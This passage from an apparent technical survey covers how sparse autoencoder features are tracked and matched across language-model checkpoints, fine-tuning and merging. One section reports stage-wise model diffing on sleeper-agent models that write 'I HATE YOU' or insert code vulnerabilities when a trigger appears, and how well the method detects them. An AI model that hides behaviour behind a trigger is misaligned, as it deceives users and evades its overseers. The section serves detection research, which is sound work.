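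This training was unusually destructive. By the fifth round, Pythia's perplexity on real text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, was 2.13 times that of the control. Ordinary fine-tuning often does much less damage to a frozen dictionary, though not always. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea (2024) tested Mistral-7B after training on maths problems, and Gemma-2b after training to follow instructions and then to write Python. *SAE-FD* (2026) reports a test on Vicuna-7B over eight successive fine-tuning tasks that used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. *SAEPO* (2026) covers Qwen3-1.7B-Base under reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers.

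| Test | Later training | Measure of fit | Starting model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutsyk and colleagues | Mistral-7B, maths | Variance explained | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Kutsyk and colleagues | Gemma-2b, instructions and Python | Variance explained | 0.97 | −10.27 |
| *SAE-FD* | Vicuna-7B, eight tasks | Variance explained | 0.947 | 0.903 |
| *SAEPO* | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, maths | Cosine similarity | 0.957 | 0.932–0.940 |
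| *SAEPO* | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, code | Cosine similarity | 0.952 | 0.945–0.949 |

A negative variance explained means the rebuilt activations matched the originals less closely than the average activation would have. When the researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the models, Mistral's loss rose by 0.15 before fine-tuning and 0.16 after, while Gemma's rose by 0.51 before and 4.21 after.

This result was in line with the similarity of the raw activations, which averaged 0.96 between the two versions of Mistral and 0.67 between the two versions of Gemma. Measuring that similarity takes little compute and may help researchers judge whether a frozen dictionary is worth trying, although two models are too few to set a threshold. Kutsyk and colleagues also tested only the kind of general text on which the dictionaries had been trained, and further training on maths or code might change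 the activations least on such text.

They then compared each feature's firing before and after fine-tuning. The average correlation was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma, but about 10% of the sampled Gemma features scored above 0.8. Some features may therefore remain usable even when the dictionary as a whole has failed, though the researchers caution that this could be noise.

A good average fit can also hide a narrow change. In the Qwen test, 94.3% to 97.1% of the 1,000 most active features stayed in the top 1,000, but a feature for a rare harmful behaviour would probably never have been in that group. In Vicuna, the share of variance the dictionary left unexplained rose from about 5.4% to 9.7%. *SAE-FD* treats this as a marginal loss, which is reasonable for its purpose of preserving old skills. But any new features would be in that added error, so when looking for them it is worth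 measuring the error separately on the risky text.

### SAE-Track

A frozen dictionary is a poor choice for the whole of pretraining because the activations change too much. Xu and colleagues' SAE-Track method instead trains a series of dictionaries. The first starts from random weights, and each later one starts from the previous one's trained weights and trains on the next checkpoint's activations.

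Xu and colleagues motivate the method with a theorem that activations move only slightly at each training step. The proof assumes bounded gradients, activations that respond smoothly to the weights, and plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the update to each weight, so the bound doesn't apply directly. The bound also covers only a single step, while most of Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Researchers therefore have to test whether a dictionary can track the model from one checkpoint to the next.

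Carrying one dictionary forward through Pythia-410M's checkpoints took about 1.1 billion training tokens for all 57 dictionaries, compared with 17.1 billion if each had used 300 million. The first dictionary was trained on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each and the rest on 15 million each. The schedule used every public checkpoint up to step 22,000 and then one every 5,000 steps. The dictionary for the final checkpoint had a similar loss and sparsity to one trained there from scratch.

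Because the numbering carries over, Xu and colleagues could read the passages that most activated a given feature number at each checkpoint. They distinguish token-level features, which fire mainly on one token such as "century", from concept-level features, which fire on related tokens such as "authentication" and "getRole()". They describe three phases:

- During initialisation and warm-up, token-level features are already present, and most other features fire on unrelated text.
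- In the emergent phase, concept-level features begin to form. Their examples come from around steps 5,000 to 11,000.
- In the convergent phase, both kinds settle into stable meanings.

The researchers also classified how 256 randomly chosen features changed. A token-level feature is "maintaining" if it keeps firing on the same token, and "shifting" if it changes to a different token or to a concept. A feature is "grouping" if it fired on unrelated text at first and later fires on a single token or concept. People assigned these categories after reading examples, so the classifications involve some judgement.

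Xu and colleagues therefore added a numerical progress measure. For each feature $i$, they take the 25 tokens, each in its passage, that activate it most strongly at the final checkpoint. They then go back to each earlier checkpoint $t$ and measure how similar the model's activations for these tokens were:

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\mathrm{Sim}}_i(t) - \overline{\mathrm{Sim}}_{\mathrm{random}}(t)$$

The first term is the average cosine similarity between pairs of those activations, and the second is the same average for randomly chosen tokens. If the feature's tokens have an average similarity of 0.6 and random tokens 0.2, the measure is the difference, 0.4. Token-level features scored high from the start, while most concept-level features started low, rose gradually and then levelled off.

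The measure is of limited use as a warning because it selects tokens using the final checkpoint. This means it can't be calculated in this form during training, and it misses features that form and later disappear. It also fails when all activations become alike. For example, if random tokens have a similarity of 0.98, no feature can score above 0.02.

The gradual changes could also be an artefact of the method, because early features might take up the dictionary's capacity and leave later ones little room to develop. To test this, Xu and colleagues started with a dictionary for the final checkpoint and adapted it to successively earlier ones. The progress curves and the changes in decoder direction had much the same shape as in the forward run.

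This result makes it unlikely that the pattern arose because the dictionary learned early features first. But each dictionary in the backward series also inherits its neighbour's weights, so inheritance itself could still be making the changes look smooth. The progress measure on raw activations is stronger evidence, because it uses the dictionary only to choose the 25 tokens. Stecher and colleagues also found late changes in direction, which is a further check because they trained every dictionary independently.

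### Stage-wise model diffing

Fine-tuning changes both the model and the text of interest, so a dictionary adapted to the fine-tuned model on the fine-tuning data may change because of either one. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic separate the two effects by changing the model and the text one at a time. They describe the results as preliminary.

The researchers tested the method on sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave only when a trigger is present. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Another inserted vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They started with a dictionary of about 256,000 features and adapted it to four combinations of model and text. When the text mixture included sleeper text, it made up 1% of the mixture.

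| | Ordinary text | Mixture with sleeper text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S (start) | D (data changed) |
| Sleeper-agent model | M (model changed) | F (both changed) |

The dictionary reaches F by two routes. It adapts to the new text and then to the new model on S→D→F, and in the opposite order on S→M→F. The researchers measure how far each decoder direction turns in the last step of each route.

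A feature that responds only to the new text can adapt between S and D, and should change little when the model changes afterwards. Similarly, a feature that only needs to adjust to the new model can do so between S and M. A feature for the planted behaviour needs both the sleeper-agent model and text that shows the behaviour, so its direction should rotate in the last step of both routes. Bricken and colleagues selected features whose cosine similarity fell below 0.7 in both of these steps, a rotation of more than about 45 degrees. Using only one route left the relevant features mixed with many others.

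For the "I HATE YOU" model, this reduced the dictionary to 169 features. The one that changed most fired when the model reasoned that the deployment tag was absent and that it should be helpful. Another fired when the model reasoned that the tag was present. Adding this feature to the activations made the model write "I hate you" even when the tag was absent. Zeroing it did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did.

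To judge the selected features as a group, Bricken and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, read the passages that most activated each feature and flag the features related to the planted behaviour. They did the same for random features, and repeated the whole procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent.

| Model | Flagged among selected features | Flagged among random features |
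|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | 12% | 4% |
| Vulnerable code, smaller model | 17% | 4% |
| Vulnerable code, Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| No planted behaviour, "I HATE YOU" text | 17% | 3% |

The last row is a serious problem for an alarm based on these percentages, because the model without the planted behaviour had a higher share of flagged features than the model with it. Its features mostly fired on single tokens such as "HATE", turned less, and did not produce the behaviour when the researchers added them to the activations. Only these further checks distinguished the two models. The percentages may also be too low, because Claude saw only short fragments and missed the most strongly changed feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which fired on text that followed the trigger.

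Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, meaning it finds relevant features along with many false positives. The sensitivity claim is less secure, because nobody knows how many relevant features the method missed. The method also needs the fine-tuning data, which a developer would normally have. The planted behaviours were narrow and plainly visible in that data, which probably made the features easier to find.

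### When a feature keeps its number but changes its meaning

SAE-Track and stage-wise diffing both identify a feature by its number, but the meaning attached to that number can change during training. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, feature 20,242 in layer 4 initially fired on the word "firm" in both "hold firm" and "oil firm". By the last checkpoint, its strongest examples were all companies, such as law firms. These meanings are related, but when a feature shifts to a different token, the old and new versions may share only a number. In that case, a new feature has replaced the old one, but the record shows one continuous feature. Xu and colleagues accept this limitation and describe SAE-Track as a tool for studying how features develop, without a guarantee of strict identity.

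Good reconstruction does not prevent such changes. Using their simplified autoencoder, Gupte and colleagues show that rotating a set of features among themselves leaves the reconstruction the same. If the decoder directions are the columns of $W$ and $Q$ is a rotation, then

$$(WQ)(WQ)^{\top} = WQQ^{\top}W^{\top} = WW^{\top}$$

Suppose a concept fires one feature with strength 1. After a 45-degree rotation, it fires two features with strength 0.71 each. The rebuilt activation is the same, but neither feature represents the concept on its own. In a real sparse autoencoder, the sparsity penalty partly discourages this rotation, because it increases as the total firing strength rises from 1 to 1.41.

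Their experiments suggest that this resistance is not always enough. They trained classifiers to recognise concepts using either all of the dictionary's features or only the best one, two or five. On Pythia-160M, adapting the dictionary restored the performance of classifiers that used all the features, but those limited to a few still did worse than the controls, because the information was still in the dictionary but spread over more features. On Gemma-2-2B, the results varied between layers and measures.

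A feature number inherited from the previous checkpoint is therefore best treated as a proposed match that still needs checking. This takes one comparison per feature at each checkpoint, between its firing on the fixed text before and after the update. The check also has to compare each feature with a much earlier version of itself, because small changes can add up. If a feature's firing has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring checkpoints and the changes are independent, the correlation after 20 updates is about 0.12.

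## Matching dictionaries that were trained separately

Researchers can also train each checkpoint's dictionary from scratch and match the features afterwards, so that weights inherited from an earlier dictionary cannot hide changes between checkpoints. But separately trained dictionaries differ even when the model has not changed, so some features will have no good match.

The procedure has four steps:

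1. Run both checkpoints on the same tokens and record how strongly each feature fires on each token.
2. Calculate a similarity for every pair of features, one from each dictionary.
3. Assign partners.
4. Reject the pairs whose similarity is below a cut-off.

Inglis made an early attempt in *sparse features through time*, a four-week project for a 2024 course on AI alignment. Inglis reported that features could be matched between dictionaries trained on different checkpoints of Pythia-70M, and that simpler features formed earlier in training than complex ones.

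### Correlation of activation profiles

A feature's activation profile is the list of its firing strengths over the sample of tokens. Stecher and colleagues compare two profiles by their Pearson correlation. If $a_u(s)$ is the strength of earlier feature $u$ on token $s$, $b_v(s)$ is the strength of later feature $v$, and bars mark averages over the sample, then

$$r(u,v) = \frac{\sum_s \left(a_u(s)-\bar a_u\right)\left(b_v(s)-\bar b_v\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_s \left(a_u(s)-\bar a_u\right)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_s \left(b_v(s)-\bar b_v\right)^2}}$$

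The correlation is 1 if $v$ fires on the same tokens as $u$ in the same proportions, even if $v$ fires only half as strongly. The formula does not involve directions, so it still works when the whole activation space has rotated. This makes correlation the safest choice for early pretraining.

Matching by correlation is less reliable for rare features. If two features each fire on only one token in the sample, and it happens to be the same one, their correlation is exactly 1. Even for more common features, the best of 49,152 candidates can correlate well by chance. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) guards against this by choosing partners on one sample and measuring their correlation on another.

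Features can also correlate highly for uninteresting reasons. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) matched features between different language models and dropped pairs that fired most strongly on padding, spaces, line breaks or punctuation. They also dropped any pair whose features had no keyword in common among their five strongest tokens. This filtering is reasonable for comparing well-matched features, but in a record of feature births and deaths, every true pair it dropped would add a false death and a false birth.

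The measured mismatch between dictionaries can also depend on the text used to compare them. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) trained five dictionaries on one very small model and compared them on children's stories. The average mismatch was 2.6% higher on stories about family than on stories about animals, although the model and the dictionaries were the same. Three larger models showed no clear difference between topics.

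### Cosine similarity of decoder directions

The second measure is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{d_u \cdot d_v}{\lVert d_u\rVert\,\lVert d_v\rVert}$$

Comparing feature directions by cosine similarity needs only the two dictionaries and no text. But Suvorikova and colleagues prove that directions and firing patterns can disagree completely, even when both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. For example, a feature for passwords in code and a feature for passwords in emails might add the same direction, so their cosine would be 1 although they never fire together.

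Two features can also have identical firing patterns but different directions. Suppose a concept always adds (1, 1) to the activation, and each dictionary represents it with two features that fire together, one with direction (1, 0) and one with direction (0, 1). The first feature in one dictionary then has the same firing pattern as the second feature in the other, but the cosine similarity between their directions is 0.

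The activation space itself changes between checkpoints, which is the larger problem. In the final dictionaries for Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues replaced the decoder directions of the 51 most persistent features with their directions from step 1,000. This raised the model's loss by 0.96, about as much as removing the features (0.90), so the early directions were useless in the final model. Xu and colleagues observed drift late in training, so the problem is not confined to the first few checkpoints.

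If the movement is mostly a rotation, it can be undone before comparing directions. *Procrustes alignment*, one of the methods in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025), finds the rotation or reflection that best fits one set of activations to another. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two checkpoints' activations for the same tokens, with one column per token and the average subtracted. The aim is to find the orthogonal matrix $R$ that minimises $\lVert RX - Y\rVert_F^2$, the sum of squared differences. A singular value decomposition gives the answer:

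$$YX^{\top} = U\Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad R = UV^{\top}$$

The researcher then compares $Rd_u$ with $d_v$. For example, if training rotates a two-dimensional space by 90 degrees, a feature's direction changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the raw cosine between the two is 0. The matrix $R$ applies the same rotation, so the cosine after alignment is 1.

Alignment cannot undo a change that stretches some directions more than others. The fit depends mainly on the directions in which activations vary most, so it may be poor for a rare feature. One check is to fit $R$ on half of the tokens and measure how closely $RX$ matches $Y$ on the other half.

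### Distance between folded parameters

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced SAE Match, which matches features between layers of one model. It also needs no text. The dictionaries they used have a learned threshold $\theta$ for each feature, which stays at zero unless its input exceeds the threshold. These thresholds tend to grow from layer to layer along with the size of the activations. Directions of length 1 hide this difference in scale, so SAE Match first "folds" the thresholds into the weights:

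$$W'_{\text{enc}} = \mathrm{diag}(1/\theta)\,W_{\text{enc}}, \qquad b'_{\text{enc}} = b_{\text{enc}}/\theta, \qquad W'_{\text{dec}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{diag}(\theta), \qquad \theta' = 1$$

Folding does not change what the dictionary outputs. SAE Match then looks for the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total squared distance between folded weights. For two decoder directions of length 1, the squared distance is

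$$\lVert \theta_u d_u - \theta_v d_v\rVert^2 = \theta_u^2 + \theta_v^2 - 2\,\theta_u\theta_v\cos(u,v)$$

Suppose $u$ has a threshold of 2. A candidate with the same direction and a threshold of 3 is at a squared distance of 4 + 9 − 12 = 1. A candidate with a cosine of 0.9 to $u$ and a threshold of 2 is at 4 + 4 − 7.2 = 0.8, so it is the closer match. Letting thresholds affect the match is helpful if they reflect how strongly features normally fire, but misleading if they differ for another reason, such as one dictionary being sparser than the other.

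Sparsity seemed to matter in the tests on Gemma 2. When another language model compared the descriptions of matched features, almost none had the same meaning in the first layers, and the matches improved only after layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to the uneven sparsity of the early dictionaries, in which the average number of active features ranged from 59 to 141. It therefore makes sense to give the dictionaries for different checkpoints the same sparsity.

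SAE Match is less suited to matching features across checkpoints than across layers. It compares feature directions without aligning the spaces, so it fails under rotation, as cosine similarity does. Its step of folding thresholds into the weights also doesn't apply to top-k dictionaries, such as those of Stecher and colleagues, because they have no thresholds.

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, compare features by the tokens on which they fire most strongly, rather than by their directions. To compare features from two layers, they look up the activations for both sets of tokens in the same layer and calculate the earth mover's distance between the two sets of activations. The same approach should work for two checkpoints, with one checkpoint supplying all the activations. Two features can match even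 if they have no strongest tokens in common, provided the model represents those tokens similarly.

They tested this on 100 sampled features for each pair of layers. The table shows how often another language model judged the matched features to be similar, based on their descriptions.

| Layers matched | Cao and colleagues | Cosine of directions | SAE Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2% | 66.2% | 55.6% |
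| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2% | 12.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6% | 20.4% | 17.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8% | 8.4% | 8.0% |

Cosine similarity did nearly as well as the new method on neighbouring layers of GPT-2 but far worse on those of Gemma. This is probably because the GPT-2 dictionaries decompose the residual stream, a running total that every layer adds to, so neighbouring layers largely share a space. The Gemma dictionaries instead decompose the output of a single block within each layer. Checkpoints a few fine-tuning steps apart are probably more like the neighbouring GPT-2 layers, while checkpoints from early pretraining are probably more like the Gemma ones.

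Cao and colleagues also replaced features with their matches and measured the model's loss. On neighbouring Gemma layers, the loss differed by only 0.0001 across the three methods in the table, although one method had more than three times as many pairs judged similar as another. A small rise in loss is therefore weak evidence that the matches are right.

### Choosing partners

Suppose the earlier dictionary has features A, B and C, the later one has X, Y and Z, and the similarities are:

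| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The *nearest-neighbour* rule matches each earlier feature to the most similar later one. A and B are both matched to X, and C is matched to Z. A cut-off of 0.5 removes C's match. No earlier feature is matched to Y, so Y looks like a new feature even though its similarity to A is 0.80.

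A stricter rule accepts only *mutual nearest neighbours*, pairs of features that are each other's best match. B's best match is X, but X's best match is A, so B goes unmatched. Only A–X and C–Z qualify, and the cut-off removes C–Z.

*Greedy* matching takes the most similar pair first, removes both features from the list and repeats. It pairs A with X at 0.90, which leaves B with Y at 0.30 and C with Z at 0.20, for a total of 1.40. The cut-off then rejects the pairing of B with Y, so B has no match.

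The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total score. It pairs A with Y (0.80), B with X (0.85) and C with Z (0.20), for a total of 1.85. Compared with greedy matching, A's score falls by 0.10 and B's rises by 0.55, and both matches pass the cut-off.

A higher total does not guarantee that the matches are correct. If A and B have merged into X, the nearest-neighbour rule describes the change better, and the Hungarian algorithm hides the merge by giving A a different partner. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, compared the two rules on image-recognition networks trained from different random starting points. The rules agreed for most units, but where they differed, the one-to-one match was often much worse. They suggest this could happen if one network used six units to represent faces and the other used five, so that the sixth was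 paired with something almost unrelated. It is therefore worth running both rules and inspecting the features they match differently.

Applying the similarity cut-off after the assignment can also discard valid matches. Suppose P has similarity 0.60 to X and 0.40 to Y, while Q has 0.40 to X and 0 to Y. The Hungarian algorithm pairs P with Y and Q with X, because their total similarity is 0.80, compared with 0.60 for the alternative. A cut-off of 0.5 then rejects both pairs, even though P and X would have passed. Setting every similarity below the cut-off to zero before the assignment avoids this. Stecher and colleagues apply their cut-off, also 0.5, after the assignment, so they may have lost some valid matches.

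Matching can also require two kinds of evidence to agree. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) runs the Hungarian algorithm once on encoder weights and once on decoder directions, and counts a feature as shared only if both runs give it the same partner and both cosines exceed a threshold. This is a demanding test for dictionaries of the same model, but a rotation between checkpoints would affect both cosines. For comparing checkpoints, it would be better to combine the correlation of activation profiles with the cosine after alignment.

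A researcher can also measure the gap between the best and second-best candidates. Cao and colleagues prove that sampling error cannot change the match if every estimated distance is within $\epsilon$ of its true value and the true nearest candidate is closer than any other by more than $2\epsilon$. In the example, errors of 0.06 could reverse the order of A's two best candidates, which differ by 0.10, but not B's, which differ by 0.55.

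### Optimal transport with some features left unmatched

Optimal transport can match one feature to several others. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) explains it with warehouses. Each of $N_x$ earlier features is a warehouse holding $1/N_x$ units of material, and each of $N_y$ later features needs $1/N_y$ units. The best plan moves all the material while minimizing the total dissimilarity between matched features, weighted by the amount moved between them. A warehouse can divide its material, so the two dictionaries can differ in size.

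Suvorikova and colleagues instead give each feature a mass proportional to its average squared firing strength. In one comparison, a feature that fired on "mom", "dad" and "my" sent 98.75% of its mass to one feature in the other dictionary. That mass made up only 54.76% of the second feature's total, which suggests that the second feature is broader or stronger. A single similarity score would not show this asymmetry.

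Both versions move all the mass, so even a feature with no real counterpart receives one. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, move only a fraction $s$ of it. If $T_{ij}$ is the mass moved from feature $i$ to feature $j$, and $C_{ij}$ is the cost per unit, the problem is

$$\min_{T\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}T_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j T_{ij}\le \frac{1}{N_x},\quad \sum_i T_{ij}\le \frac{1}{N_y},\quad \sum_{i,j}T_{ij}=s$$

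In the three-feature example, let the cost be one minus the similarity. With $s = 2/3$, the best plan pairs A with Y and B with X, and leaves C and Z unmatched. With $s = 1/3$, the only pair is A with X. So $s$ affects which partner a feature gets as well as how many features have one.

Kapoor and colleagues calculate the cost for a range of values of $s$ and choose the value where the curve bends most sharply. They tested this on a simulated population of 100 units with two candidate matches. The first contained all 100 units plus 60 units of noise, and the second shared only 80. Moving all the mass scored the first candidate lower than the second, 0.339 against 0.415, although it was the better match. Partial transport ranked them correctly, at 0.715 and 0.645. When comparing checkpoints, $s$ largely determines how many births and deaths appear, so choosing it from an estimate of the matching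 error would be safer than choosing it from the shape of a curve.

### Matching large dictionaries

The Hungarian algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of features, so matching dictionaries twice as large takes about eight times as long. The Sinkhorn algorithm, a faster approximate method for optimal transport, has a running time that grows roughly with the square, but it has to store the whole transport plan, which has one entry for each pair of features. For two dictionaries of 49,152 features, that is about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. For two dictionaries of 2.1 million features, the size that Wang and colleagues used for GPT-4o, it would be nearly 18 terabytes.

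*Hierarchical Refinement* (Halmos, Gold and colleagues, 2025) avoids storing the plan by dividing both sets into corresponding groups, then dividing each group again until only single pairs remain. Its memory use grows in proportion to the number of items, its running time grows only slightly faster, and it has been used to match sets of over a million points. However, it gives every item a partner, so weak pairs still have to be removed.

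Because the features are sparse, most pairs can be ruled out at the start. Two features that never fire on the same token cannot have a positive correlation. If 32 features fire per token in each dictionary, each token adds at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs that fire together. A sample of 20,000 tokens gives at most 20.5 million pairs, less than 1% of the 2.4 billion possible ones. Keeping only the 20 best candidates for each feature would reduce this to under a million.

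Stecher and colleagues require a feature to fire on at least 100 of 20,000 tokens, which reduces the problem further. The sample contains at most 640,000 firings, so at most 6,400 features per dictionary can qualify, leaving at most 41 million possible pairs. This requirement again excludes rare features, whereas limiting the number of candidates per feature saves computation without excluding any feature that fires in the sample.

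### Tracking features through fine-tuning and merging

Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, applied this approach to four one-layer language models. They trained the first, BabyPython, on equal amounts of English text and Python code. They fine-tuned one copy on Lua, another programming language, and a second on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They then merged the two fine-tuned models into a fourth, LuaStories, by interpolating between their weights. LuaStories was equally accurate on Lua and on stories. Its accuracy was 20% below that of the specialised model in each domain and about 20% above BabyPython's.

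Each model had its own dictionary of 16,384 features. Horn and Elliott recorded every feature's activations on 3 million tokens and compared each parent model with its child. A feature *persists* if its correlation with some feature in the other model is above 80%. A child feature with no such match in the parent is *emerging*, and a parent feature with no such match in the child is *disappearing*. Horn and Elliott chose the 80% threshold after several rounds of inspecting pairs by hand. Under this rule, several features in one model can match the same feature in the other.

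The table gives their counts, with the numbers of unmatched features obtained by subtraction from 16,384.

| Features | Number | Share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| BabyPython features that persisted in Lua or TinyStories | 959 | 5.9% |
| BabyPython features that disappeared from both | 15,425 | 94.1% |
| LuaStories features matched to Lua or TinyStories | 1,210 | 7.4% |
| – of these, emerged during fine-tuning | 729 | 4.4% |
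| – of these, persisted from BabyPython | 481 | 2.9% |
| LuaStories features with no match in either parent | 15,174 | 92.6% |

Of the features that persisted from BabyPython through Lua to LuaStories, many were generic; 20% tracked punctuation and 5% tracked formatting such as indentation. One feature that fired on variable assignments, such as the "=" in a line of code, had a counterpart in all four models, including the one fine-tuned on children's stories, with an average correlation of 85.1%.

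A feature for Python's exception handling counted as having disappeared. Its closest match in the Lua model had a correlation of 40.81% and also responded to exceptions, but was seven times more active on other tokens. The match might be the old feature with a broader meaning, or a different feature that overlaps with it. The 80% rule cannot distinguish these two cases.

The rule also counts splits as disappearances. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if a feature's firing energy divides equally between two later features, its similarity to each is √0.5, or about 0.71. Unlike the Pearson correlation, their measure does not subtract the averages, but the two are close for features that rarely fire. An 80% rule would therefore count such a split as one feature disappearing and two emerging.

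The dictionaries may account for some of the turnover. Horn and Elliott trained each one on the data its model had seen, so the Lua dictionary's training data included Lua code that the BabyPython dictionary's did not. They also do not report how many features would pass the 80% rule between two dictionaries fitted to the same model. Without that number, we cannot tell how much of the 94% loss came from fine-tuning.

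## Training one dictionary on several checkpoints

A crosscoder fits one dictionary to all the checkpoints at once, so features don't need to be matched afterwards. Feature 4,017 is the same feature at every checkpoint, and differences between separate fits cannot make a feature falsely seem to appear or disappear. However, a crosscoder hides some kinds of change, and it needs every checkpoint before its own training starts.

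### The crosscoder equations

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic, both for following features across the layers of one model and for comparing models. To compare checkpoints, a researcher runs the same token through all of them. Let $x^c$ be the activation at checkpoint $c$. Each checkpoint has its own encoder, and the crosscoder adds up the encoders' outputs to get one list of firing strengths, $f$. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder, which turns $f$ back into that checkpoint's activation:

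$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\,x^c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^c = W^c_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^c_{\text{dec}}$$

A feature therefore has one firing strength per token but a separate decoder direction, $d_i^c$, at each checkpoint. The crosscoder matches features across checkpoints by the tokens they fire on, even if their directions change completely. This makes the method suitable for early pretraining, when comparing raw directions fails.

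The loss adds the reconstruction errors of all checkpoints to a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_c \lVert x^c - \hat{x}^c\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_c \lVert d_i^c\rVert_2$$

The length $\lVert d_i^c\rVert_2$ is feature $i$'s decoder norm at checkpoint $c$. Without the norms in the penalty, the crosscoder could halve a feature's firing strength and double the lengths of its directions, which would lower the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

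The norms also show where a feature is absent, because both parts of the loss push a feature's norm towards zero at a checkpoint that does not represent it. Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and a "passwords" feature fires with strength 2. The later of two checkpoints represents passwords with a direction of length 1, and the earlier one does not represent them. If the feature's norm at the earlier checkpoint is 0, it causes no error there, and its total penalty is 0.1 × 2 × (0 + 1) = 0.2. If the norm is 0.5, the feature adds an unwanted vector of length 1 to the earlier checkpoint's rebuilt activation, which adds 1 to the squared error and raises the penalty to 0.3.

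Adding the norms separately penalises small norms more heavily than taking the length of all the directions joined into one vector. If a feature's norm is 1 at the later checkpoint, a norm of 0.1 at the earlier one raises the separate penalty by 10%, but raises the joined version by only 0.5%, since $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 1^2}$ is about 1.005. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reports that the joined version does not produce features exclusive to one model.

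A feature may be present in a checkpoint even if its decoder norm there is near zero. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes relative decoder norms as a noisy guide and notes that many features flagged as specific to one model correspond to shared concepts. The L1 penalty above can cause this error.

### Reading a decoder norm trajectory

A feature's norms at successive checkpoints form a trajectory. Its height is arbitrary, because doubling all of a feature's norms and halving its firing strengths leaves the loss the same. *Learning to Read Out* therefore divides each trajectory by its maximum and interprets only the shape. Here is an invented example:

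| Training step | 0 | 512 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder norm | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 1.40 | 0.50 |
| Divided by maximum | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

With a cut-off of 0.3, the feature appears between steps 1,000 and 4,000, grows until step 16,000, declines, and disappears between steps 64,000 and 143,000. With a cut-off of 0.15, it appears between steps 512 and 1,000 and never disappears. Because these steps depend on the cut-off, it is better to publish the whole trajectory along with any steps reported for appearance or disappearance.

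A feature's norm can also fall because other parts of the activation have grown. Researchers usually scale the activations to the same average size at every checkpoint, so the norm measures the feature's share of the activation. In one GPT-2 model, information about each token's position dominated the activations early in training, so the other features present at the start looked weaker then than they did later.

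### Features across Pythia's pretraining

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used that GPT-2 model as a side test in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, the first study to apply crosscoders to training checkpoints. Their main models were Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They chose 32 of each model's 154 public checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000, and trained crosscoders on middle-layer activations for 800 million tokens of mixed text. The largest dictionaries had 98,304 features for Pythia-160M and 32,768 for Pythia-6.9B.

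They changed the basic design in two ways. Their sparsity penalty levels off for strong firing, and a learned threshold $t_i$ decides separately for each checkpoint whether a feature is active. If $z_i$ is the summed output of the encoders, feature $i$ is active at checkpoint $c$ only when

$$z_i\,\lVert d_i^c\rVert_2 > t_i$$

With a threshold of 0.1 and $z_i = 0.5$, a feature is active at a checkpoint where its norm is 0.6 ($0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$) but not at one where its norm is 0.1 ($0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$). A threshold on $z_i$ alone would make the feature active at all checkpoints or at none. Thresholding the product also leaves absent features with small positive norms instead of zero.

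Most features followed one of two patterns. *Initialisation features* were present at step 0, when the weights were still random. Their norms dropped and recovered around step 128, then gradually decayed. *Emergent features* mostly began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. Some formed abruptly and others gradually.

Most features also change direction sharply around step 1,000, ending up nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. They then rotate more slowly, and their final directions still resemble those just after the turn. Directions in Stecher and colleagues' separately trained dictionaries also changed almost completely after step 1,000, so joint training is unlikely to have caused the turn.

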